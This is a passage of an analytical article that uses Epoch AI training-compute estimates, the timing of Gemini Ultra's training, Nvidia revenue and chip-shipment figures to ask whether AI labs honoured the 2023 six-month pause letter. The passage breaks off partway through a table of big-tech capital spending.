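# Did AI scaling pause in 2023? What training-compute data show

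## What the letter asked for and how training compute is measured

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, earlier that month. Staff at the Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 31,000 people have signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

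The Institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, said that the call concerned only "a very small pool of actors" able to train at this scale. The Institute later gave 22 September 2023 as the end of the six months in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), so the period to examine runs from 22 March to 22 September.

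Nobody in 2023 had the means to verify such a pause. The letter listed a system for tracking large pools of computing power among the things governments should build, and in September the Institute was still recommending that owners of such pools be required to register them. Without a register, outsiders have to use scattered public information to work out what the labs were training.

### "More powerful" and "larger"

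The letter's threshold is based on what a system can do, but in the FAQ the Institute referred to "models larger than GPT-4". To the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, the Institute replied that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for the resulting model's power. A pause could therefore apply to runs above some threshold, which the Institute did not specify.

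The two readings usually give the same answer, because labs have mostly built better models by using more computation. They can differ, though. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The European Commission, which uses training compute as a criterion in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, acknowledges that it is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

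Compute data can test only whether anyone trained a model with more computation than GPT-4 during the window. A lab could have broken the letter's terms by training a more capable model with less computation, and the compute data would not show it. A lab could also have used more computation and produced a less capable model, which would have broken the FAQ's version of the request but not the letter's.

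### Three claims about what happened

Discussions of the letter often conflate the claims that labs paused, that scaling slowed, and that the letter caused either, though each claim requires a different kind of evidence.

A single training run larger than GPT-4's, under way at any point between 22 March and 22 September 2023, would refute the claim that labs paused. A model's release date alone does not show whether it was being trained in that period, because labs release models months after they begin training them. Confirming a pause is far harder, because it would require knowing about every large run in the world, including any that a lab never announced.

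In the letter, the Institute quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models, and replied, "We agree. That point is now." Such a slowdown is a change in a rate, so the evidence for it has to be a trend that starts well before the window and continues well after it. Even then, it would be hard to detect. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that training compute grew about fourfold a year, which means it doubled every six months. If the largest runs had stopped growing for the whole window, they would have ended it only a factor of two below their earlier path. Epoch AI considers even the best-documented estimates in its database accurate only to within a factor of three. Fitting a trend through many models averages out some of that error, but few models are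 at the frontier at any one time.

Showing that the letter caused a pause or slowdown requires comparing what the labs did with what they would have done without it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the letter by saying that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If OpenAI then trained nothing larger than GPT-4 until the autumn, that would fit both the letter's request and a plan made before the letter appeared. Compute records alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but minutes of a decision or evidence that a lab changed an announced schedule could.

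The usual view is that the letter did not bring about a pause. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who led the call as the Institute's president, did not dispute this when Albergotti (2023) interviewed him on the day the six months ran out, for *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he said. He described his main aim as making it safe to discuss whether to slow down. By that measure he thought the letter was a great success, and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate. Asked whether the technology had moved faster or slower than he expected over the six months, he answered "About as expected." Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, was harsher, saying in the Institute's statement the day before that AI companies were "recklessly rushing to build more and more powerful systems".

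Both men follow the industry closely, and Tegmark said he had been talking to the companies' leaders. But neither named a training run larger than GPT-4's or gave a figure for anyone's compute. Both also wanted regulation, and describing the companies as racing ahead supported the case for it. Their verdict may well be right, but checking it requires compute figures, because it rests on their word and "about as expected" is very vague about whether there was a slowdown.

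### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers state chip speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Training totals are so large that they are written in powers of ten; 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros.

Some developers publish a model's total training compute, but most leading ones do not. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the two direct ways to estimate an unpublished total. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two similar methods, one based on hardware and one on architecture.

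One way is to count the arithmetic that the model itself requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. The factor of six comes from two stages of training. Predicting the next token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. If a developer trains on the same text more than once, its tokens are counted on each pass. In a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters are counted.

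*Estimation*, the part of Epoch AI's documentation that covers these methods, uses the translation model from the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* as an early example. The developers trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. Adding up the operations in each layer gives about 3.1 × 10⁸ per token to make a prediction. Multiplying that by three to include the corrections, and then by the number of tokens, gives 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

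The other way starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and this waiting increases when thousands of them share one job. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large runs at 30 to 50%, but cites about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

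Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that avoids guessing the hardware's utilisation. When a developer reveals too little for either calculation, Epoch AI may make a rough estimate of training compute from the model's test scores.

### Epoch AI's database

The estimates go into a public database, which held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can be added only if it was actually trained and there is reliable documentation that it exists, so a run that a lab kept entirely secret cannot appear. Staff look for new models in lab announcements, news coverage, benchmark results and academic literature, and they aim to add the most prominent ones within days of release. They mark a model as notable if, for instance, it advanced the state of the art, cost more than a million dollars to train or has over a million monthly users. Epoch AI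 calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

The recorded figure covers the compute used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and for training any earlier model that the developer built upon. Later fine-tuning is recorded in a separate column. When a lab uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, Epoch AI leaves open whether the larger model's training compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

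### The estimate for GPT-4

GPT-4 is the yardstick for the whole question, and Epoch AI puts it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three million times the 2017 translation model. It used the hardware method, with these inputs:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 25,000 Nvidia A100s | Secondhand reports |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days, or about 8.2 million seconds | Secondhand reports |
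| Peak speed | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip | Nvidia's specification |
| Utilisation | About one third | Implied by Epoch AI's total |

Epoch AI's table of models lists the chip count, and Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the duration. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post on GPT-4's likely size, gives the peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 25,000 chips would do 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations over 95 days. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁵.

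OpenAI has confirmed neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. Epoch AI says that its estimate rests on "secondhand reporting". The best-known report is *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), which appeared in July, in the middle of the window. OpenAI kept the architecture closed, but Patel and Wong, who wrote for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, said they had gathered their information "from many sources".

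The leaked accounts differ on the size of the cluster. SemiAnalysis has since put it at about 20,000 A100s, a fifth fewer than in Epoch AI's table, running for the same 90 to 100 days. Yet its total, 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is almost identical, which is possible only if the chips ran at about 42% of their peak speed instead of 33%. Counting operations gives a similar total. Unconfirmed figures give GPT-4 about 280 billion parameters in use per token and 13 trillion training tokens, and six times their product is 2.2 × 10²⁵. All these numbers may come from the same few people, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

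Inflection, a rival developer, reported that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which provides a partial check on the GPT-4 estimate. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as its predecessor, for which Inflection had published a figure of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On that assumption, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. However, Inflection may have based its comparison on the same leaks.

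With 20,000 to 25,000 chips, 90 to 100 days and a utilisation of 30 to 50%, GPT-4's training compute falls between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the leaks are roughly right, a run of more than about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP was larger than GPT-4's, but a run only slightly above the estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ may not have been. Epoch AI's stated margin of error is much wider. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" entry, its lowest grade, for which it claims only a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 31 either way. (Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives GPT-4 the milder label "Low-precision".) Taken literally, that factor gives a range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from less than Epoch AI gives for Google's PaLM of 2022 to more than it gives for xAI's Grok 4 of 2025. That range is too wide for any useful comparison with GPT-4, but the grade is a broad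 category for entries that rest on guesswork, and the reports about GPT-4 are more specific.

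## The training-compute record before, during and after the six months

Whether scaling slowed in 2023 depends on how fast training compute had been growing before. In 2024 Epoch AI measured this with data running to May of that year and three times as many compute estimates as in 2022. It recommended summarising recent growth as four to five times a year, based on several overlapping series:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
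|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5x | 3x to 10x |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 5x | 4x to 6x |

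For frontier language models, Epoch AI now gives growth of about 5x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x.

The second row covers the years closest to the window, and its interval is very wide because the period is so short. If training compute had been growing at 4.4x a year and then stopped growing everywhere for six months, average growth from February 2022 to May 2024 would have been about 3.2x a year, well inside the interval.

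### The search for a break in the trend

Epoch AI also tested whether growth had changed at some point. It fitted four curves: steady exponential growth, exponential growth whose rate changes once, exponential growth with a sudden jump or drop, and growth that keeps accelerating. It scored each curve on fit, with a penalty for complexity, and repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the data. No alternative reliably beat steady exponential growth for notable models as a whole, but for frontier models, the curve with one change of rate beat it in every resample.

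That change was a slowdown. Epoch AI dates it to about 2018, about five years before the letter, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. It estimates that training compute has grown 4.2x a year since then. This figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games; including them lowers it to 3.3x. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments were small for the computers available, so developers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

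These tests could easily have missed a pause in 2023. If the labs had stopped for six months and then resumed at the old rate, the data would contain a step down, which the third curve could in principle capture. If the labs had later caught up, no lasting change would remain. Epoch AI also excluded any break that left fewer than ten models on one side, which makes a late break hard to detect in the short list of frontier models.

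### Releases lag behind training

Judged by release dates, the six months look like a pause. Among models released between 22 March and 22 September 2023, Google's PaLM 2 has the largest training-compute estimate from Epoch AI, at 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the estimate for GPT-4. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July, is 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

But after pretraining, a lab still has to fine-tune a model and test it, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 months before releasing it. With a delay of six months, a run that ended during the window would surface between late September 2023 and late March 2024. The runs themselves have also been getting longer, by about 1.5x a year since 2018, according to Epoch AI. The models to examine are therefore mostly those that came out after the window had closed:

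| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence rating | Training dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 15 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Ended months before release |
| Titan (Amazon) | 28 September 2023 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | None listed | Unknown |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 6 November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Unknown |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection) | 22 November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Unknown |
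| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 6 December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Probably at least partly in the window |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 4 March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Unknown |

Only Gemini 1.0 Ultra has a training-compute figure well above GPT-4's. GPT-4 Turbo's figure is 5% higher, but the method behind it is far too rough for that difference to be meaningful.

OpenAI and Anthropic published too little about GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus for Epoch AI to calculate their training compute directly, so it estimated the compute from their benchmark scores. For each of several benchmarks, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute was known. It then found the compute at which each curve reached the score of the model being estimated, and took the median across benchmarks. To check the method, it hid the true figure for each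 known model in turn and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave more than four times the true figure.

The method works best if the models turn compute into performance about equally well. Epoch AI fitted its curves to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, which Meta began releasing in April 2024. In 2023 a lab probably needed more compute to reach the same scores, so the estimate for GPT-4 Turbo may be too low. We also can't tell from a test score whether OpenAI trained GPT-4 Turbo from scratch or built it on GPT-4.

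### Was Google training Gemini Ultra in the window?

The claim that the labs paused therefore depends largely on Gemini Ultra. On 10 May 2023, seven weeks into the six months, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the company's developer conference about Gemini, its next large model. According to Google's summary of the speech (2023), Gemini was "still in training" and had yet to be fine-tuned and tested for safety. AIwire (2023) reported that company representatives would not say whether Google was using its newest chips to train it.

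Pichai did not say which size of Gemini he meant. Google's December 2023 technical report, *Gemini*, describes the model in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. It does not date any of the training runs, and it lists Ultra's compute as "Not reported". Google pretrained Pro in a matter of weeks with a fraction of Ultra's resources, so Pichai could have meant a much smaller run than Ultra's.

The hardware helps establish when Ultra was trained. Google trained it on its own TPUv4 chips, which it installs in groups of 4,096, and linked groups in several data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Google used about 57,000 chips, or fourteen groups, though Google has not confirmed this. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30 to 50% utilisation, that many chips would take 74 to 123 days to perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

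Google very probably trained Ultra at least partly inside the window, because a run of that length is hard to fit outside it. Only 75 days passed between 22 September and 6 December, when Google published Ultra's test results, so even the fastest run would have left about a day for fine-tuning and testing. Google also seems unlikely to have finished Ultra before 22 March. It would then have had its strongest model ready when it told the public seven weeks later that Gemini was still in training and moved its chatbot to the weaker PaLM 2. And the head of Google DeepMind was still describing Gemini as "in sort of training or fine-tuning" on 3 November, according to *Google DeepMind Gemini*, a web page that tracks the model's development.

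It is less certain that Ultra was larger than GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP combines test scores with what is known about the hardware. This is above 3.4 × 10²⁵, the upper end of the range for GPT-4 if the leaks about it are roughly right. But if the estimate is twice the true figure, Ultra took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is inside that range. In the technical report, Google calls Ultra a "significant increase in scale" over PaLM 2 but does not compare its compute with GPT-4's.

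In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) predicted on 28 August that Google would exceed GPT-4's total pretraining compute fivefold before the end of the year. That would be about 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the estimate for Ultra. They also wrote that the next iteration of Gemini was already in training, which would mean a second Google run during the six months. The next Gemini model to appear was 1.5 Pro, in February 2024, which Epoch AI estimates used only 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

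The letter referred to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, and Ultra's lead in performance was also modest. Google reported new best results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Ultra scored 90.0% and GPT-4 87.3% when each could draw on 32 attempts at a question. When each gave a single answer without working through the problem first, Ultra scored 84.0% and GPT-4 84.2%, according to *Gemini*.

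Even so, the most likely account is that Google spent part of the six months doing what the letter asked labs not to do. The evidence is a single Google training run, and its compute is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

### Growth from GPT-4 onwards

Comparing GPT-4 with Gemini Ultra also gives the most direct measure of growth across the window. On the central estimates, Ultra took 2.4 times as much training compute and came out 0.73 years later, a growth rate of 3.3x a year. That is a little below the usual 4x to 5x, but a small error in either estimate has a large effect over such a short interval. If the Gemini figure is off by a factor of two, the true rate was 1.3x a year if the figure is too high, or 8.5x if it is too low.

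A longer interval gives a steadier estimate of the growth rate. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, 1.9 years after GPT-4. In its table of models and their hardware, Epoch AI lists Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17 times GPT-4, or growth of 4.3x a year. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives a higher figure, 4.6 × 10²⁶, which raises the rate to 4.9x. Both rates agree with the earlier trend. An error of a factor of two in the lower figure would change the rate only to 3.0x or 6.2x.

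This is reasonable evidence that scaling did not slow for long, but weak evidence about whether it slowed during those six months, because a lab that fell behind in 2023 had more than a year to catch up.

### What a six-month stop would look like

If all labs had stopped for the full six months and then resumed growth of 4x to 5x a year, the training compute of their largest models would have stayed below the trend by a factor of 2 to 2.2. That gap is about the average error of a compute estimate made from benchmark scores. The figures for two of the six models in the table come from such estimates, and Gemini Ultra's is partly based on one.

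The trend line is not precise enough to show whether scaling paused for six months either. Epoch AI tested its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3, which was released in May 2020 and took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. By December 2023, the largest model should have taken 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 4x growth a year, or 8 × 10²⁵ at 5x. Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵, falls between the two, which Epoch AI counts in favour of its growth rates. But a six-month pause would have lowered the 5x projection to 3.6 × 10²⁵, close to the 4x projection without a pause, so the Ultra estimate is compatible with either.

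A stop would have to last considerably longer to be visible in a single model's compute estimate. Even Epoch AI's best-documented estimates can be off by a factor of three, and compute growing four to five times a year takes eight to ten months to increase that much. Estimates from benchmark scores can be off by a factor of five, which is equal to a year or slightly more of growth.

### The apparent stall after GPT-4

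A longer gap in the record might be visible despite these errors. After Gemini Ultra in December 2023, no model in Epoch AI's table has a higher compute estimate until Grok 3, fourteen months later. Other companies were catching up with GPT-4 in 2024, but no developer clearly surpassed it. The leading releases that year were in the range GPT-4 and Ultra had already reached, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and 3.0 × 10²⁵ for Grok-2.

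At the end of 2024, an observer would have had good reason to say that scaling had stalled. The largest training-compute estimate was only 2.4 times GPT-4's, which is growth of 1.6x a year since GPT-4's release. Growth of 4x a year would have brought it to about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the actual figure. A few models from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, have no estimate and may have been larger than they appear, but only a very large one would close that gap.

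The case is stronger for OpenAI, whose chief executive said in 2023 that it was not training GPT-5. GPT-4o used an estimated 1.8 times the compute of GPT-4, based on benchmark scores. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, one Epoch AI list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another gives 2.1 × 10²⁶, which imply growth of 1.8x or 3.2x a year since GPT-4. Both rates are below the 5x a year at which the training compute of OpenAI's largest models grew until May 2024, although the higher rate is within that estimate's uncertainty interval.

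The main objection to the stall argument is that the largest runs have always grown in jumps. In October 2021, more than 16 months after GPT-3, Microsoft and Nvidia released Megatron-Turing NLG, which set a record with less than three times GPT-3's training compute. That is growth of about 2.1x a year, which would have looked like a stall too. GPT-4 then used more than eight times the compute of Google's PaLM, which was only eleven months older. Grok 3 was a similar jump. It used seven to nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, which was 1.2 years older, while growth of four to five times a year would have produced a 5.3x to 6.9x increase over that period.

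New clusters account for much of this pattern. Once a lab is using its largest cluster fully, it can train a bigger model only by running for longer, using the chips more efficiently or building a bigger cluster. Epoch AI's estimated growth rates imply that more chips and faster chips together account for about two-thirds of the growth since 2018. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. An H100 is about three times as fast as the A100s that OpenAI used for GPT-4, but Meta used fewer chips, so its cluster was only about twice as fast as OpenAI's. The 80,000 chips that Epoch AI lists for Grok 3 were together about ten times as fast as OpenAI's cluster, but H100s were too scarce in 2023 for a lab to assemble that many.

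The objection explains the gap well, and the timing is also evidence against the letter as its cause. If labs had held back large runs during the six months, the missing models would mainly be those due in late 2023 and early 2024, but Gemini Ultra, the largest model before Grok 3, came out in that period. OpenAI, however, released nothing clearly larger than GPT-4 in those months, and its compute record is equally consistent with a decision to hold back and with a wait for chips.

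## Chip shipments, data centres and capital spending

Labs were waiting for chips in 2023. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology research firm, projected that the year's supply of high-end AI servers would fall more than 35% short of demand, because factories had too little capacity for the packaging step that joins a chip to its memory. Sales, data-centre and spending figures therefore help show whether the industry was preparing for larger models. They are less direct evidence of whether labs complied with the letter. It asked labs to stop certain training runs but did not mention buying hardware, so a lab could have complied in full while ordering as many chips as it could get.

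### From a decision to a training run

Nvidia's supply chain is long. *Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, August 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical order. Nvidia orders chips from its manufacturer, TSMC, in March. After TSMC delivers the finished chips, Foxconn mounts them on modules and Wistron assembles the modules into boards of eight. Nvidia ships the boards to a server maker in July and records the revenue then. The server maker records its own revenue in October, and a cloud company can rent out the finished machines in November. Patel, Xie and Nishball say the example exaggerates the delays, and each step usually takes less time.

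In the third quarter of 2023, server makers quoted waits of 36 to 52 weeks for machines with H100s, according to *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*, by Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis of the market research firm Omdia. The largest cloud companies probably waited less, since they were getting most of the supply. Building a new data centre takes several years, with long waits for permits, construction and grid connections, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), an analyst's annual review of cloud spending.

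These delays give a rough calendar for an order placed, or withheld, during the six months:

| Step | Earliest effect | Latest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia records the revenue | Late July 2023 | About June 2024 |
| Buyer receives the servers | About October 2023 | September 2024 |
| Training run starts | November 2023 | Late 2024 |
| Lab releases the model | About August 2024 | Mid-2025 |

The last row assumes three months of training and six months of fine-tuning and testing. The relevant periods are therefore Nvidia's four fiscal quarters from August 2023 to July 2024 and, for the cloud companies' spending, the last quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024. Any changes in shipments in the spring of 2023 resulted mostly from decisions made before the letter.

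### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, and these are the most reliable figures in this part of the evidence. That revenue was $14.51 billion in the quarter to October 2023, up 41% on the previous quarter. Tickergate's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Revenue & Revenue Breakdown* lists the earlier results, and Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform* lists those from February 2024 onwards.

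| Fiscal quarter ending | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Could it reflect orders made in the window? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 3.75 | No |
| July 2022 | 3.81 | No |
| October 2022 | 3.83 | No |
| January 2023 | 3.62 | No |
| April 2023 | 4.28 | No |
| July 2023 | 10.32 | Hardly |
| October 2023 | 14.51 | Yes |
| January 2024 | 18.40 | Yes |
| April 2024 | 22.56 | Yes |
| July 2024 | 26.27 | Yes |
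| October 2024 | 30.77 | Mostly later orders |
| January 2025 | 35.58 | Mostly later orders |

The most striking jump, from $4.28 billion to $10.32 billion, came in the middle of the window, but it is weak evidence that anyone ignored the letter. The chips took four to five months to go from the start of production to sale, so most of them were already being made when the letter appeared. The day before the letter came out, NVIDIA (2023) announced that its H100 servers were in full production and that OpenAI would use H100s on Microsoft's cloud.

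The four quarters that could reflect a decision made in the window all set records. That rules out a large, general cut in orders, but not restraint by one or two labs. While there was a queue, any chips that a lab turned down would have gone to the next customer, leaving Nvidia's revenue unchanged. If demand exceeded supply by as much as DIGITIMES projected, buyers would have had to cut their orders by more than a third before shipments fell. The queue lasted into 2024. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in December 2024 that the company had been short of chips that year, according to *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024).

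### How many chips

Nvidia does not publish quarterly unit sales. Omdia's estimates, the most widely quoted, are about 300,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2023 and nearly 500,000 H100s and A100s together in the third.

The first estimate became famous as a weight. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter* reported that Omdia put the quarter's shipments at over 900 tons, at about three kilograms a chip. Omdia calculated the weight from its estimate of the number of chips, so the weight is not an independent check on that estimate. For the third quarter, Galabov and colleagues compared the estimate with Nvidia's $14.5 billion of revenue and found that it fitted their forecast.

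Epoch AI works from revenue in the first place. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it takes the part of data-centre revenue that comes from computing hardware, divides it among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides by estimated prices. For 2023 it assumes $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 and $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100. The results are lower than Omdia's:

| Chips sold, 2023 | Omdia | Epoch AI |
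|---|---|---|
| H100s, second quarter | About 300,000 | 151,000 (128,000 to 179,000) |
| H100s, third quarter | No separate figure | 260,000 (219,000 to 307,000) |
| H100s and A100s, third quarter | Nearly 500,000 | 315,000 |

Epoch AI separately counts the H800 and A800, the versions Nvidia made for China. Including them would raise Epoch AI's third-quarter total to 400,000. Different quarter dates may also explain some of the second-quarter gap. Nvidia's strong quarter ran from May to July, but Epoch AI spreads sales over calendar quarters, so its second quarter includes a weaker April.

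Even so, 300,000 looks too high if it means H100s alone. Computing hardware and related services brought in about 82% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that fiscal year. At that share, they would have brought in roughly $8.5 billion in the quarter to July. At Epoch AI's lowest price, 300,000 H100s would have cost $8.1 billion, leaving almost nothing for the A100s that Nvidia was still selling. Epoch AI's model has also passed a better test. It estimates that Nvidia sold 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation outside China by October 2025, close to the 4 million that Nvidia's chief executive has reported.

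By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia delivered about one and a half times as much computing power between April and September 2023 as in the previous fourteen months. (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and it counts them when they are delivered, which may be some time before they are running.)

None of this covers Google's own chips, which matter most here because Google trained Gemini Ultra on them. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 250,000 TPUv4s between October 2022 and June 2023, more than four times the number it probably used for Ultra. In the third quarter, TPUv4 deliveries fell to 11,000 while deliveries of a newer model, the TPU v5e, doubled to 249,000, so the fall in TPUv4s alone is not evidence that Google stopped work.

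### Did Microsoft and Meta each buy 150,000 H100s in one quarter?

Omdia also estimated that Microsoft and Meta had each bought 150,000 H100s, three times as many as Google, Amazon or Oracle. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* included this in the third-quarter estimate, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the two companies were expected to receive more than 150,000 each by the end of the year. TechSpot's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing* also took the figure to cover deliveries up to then.

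The figure almost certainly covers the whole of 2023 rather than a single quarter. At $27,000 each, 150,000 H100s would have cost Meta about $4 billion, out of total capital spending of $6.5 billion in the third quarter. At 150,000 a quarter, Microsoft would have bought 600,000 in a year, but Omdia estimated that it bought only 485,000 chips of this generation in 2024, when Nvidia was producing far more of them.

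Microsoft's full-year total may have been higher than 150,000. One customer, probably Microsoft, accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year to January 2024, according to *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*. That is about $11.6 billion, enough to buy more than 350,000 H100s at Epoch AI's average price, although some of it would have gone on networking equipment and other chips.

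### Why TechInsights counted 3.76 million

The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, up 42% on 2022, as Data Center Dynamics reported. Epoch AI's figures for the A100, the H100 and their Chinese versions add up to only 1.3 million.

TechInsights probably counted many cheaper chips that Epoch AI leaves out, which companies use for lighter work such as running finished models and processing video. The average price per chip supports this explanation. Nvidia's computing revenue for the fiscal year that roughly matches 2022 was $11.3 billion, and dividing it by TechInsights' implied 2.65 million GPUs gives about $4,300 each, less than half the price of an A100. The cheaper chips also make TechInsights' count a bad guide to training capacity. It grew by 42% in a year when Nvidia's computing revenue more than tripled.

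Counts of whole servers are a worse guide to AI scaling, because a fall in total shipments can easily be mistaken for a pause. Total server shipments in the third quarter of 2023 were 26% lower than a year earlier, according to Galabov and colleagues, and DIGITIMES found that shipments to Meta and Google each fell by more than 10% in that quarter alone. Both sources report that large cloud companies were spending on expensive AI servers and buying fewer ordinary ones.

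### Clusters that opened in 2023 and 2024

A frontier training run needs thousands of connected chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, with Epoch AI, 2025) provides the broadest public dataset of such clusters. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, drawn from company announcements, news reports and other public material. The performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5x a year over that period, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. The largest system in the dataset as of March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which opened in 2024 and had grown to 200,000 chips.

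The trend continued past the window, but the dataset is too incomplete to show a gap of a few months. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and a cluster may be missing because its owner never announced it. At 2.5x growth a year, a six-month halt would leave the largest cluster a factor of 1.6 below trend, which a single new machine could make up. Opening dates also reflect earlier decisions, since a company that opened a cluster in the summer of 2023 had probably committed to it well before March.

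### Capital spending

Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta own much of the computing power that AI labs use, and they publish their spending every quarter. The table uses their cash-flow statements to show how much cash each paid for property and equipment, in billions of dollars. Totals may differ slightly from the sums of the rounded figures.

| Calendar quarter | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Total |
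|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 5.3 | 35.4 |
| Q2 2022 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 37.0 |
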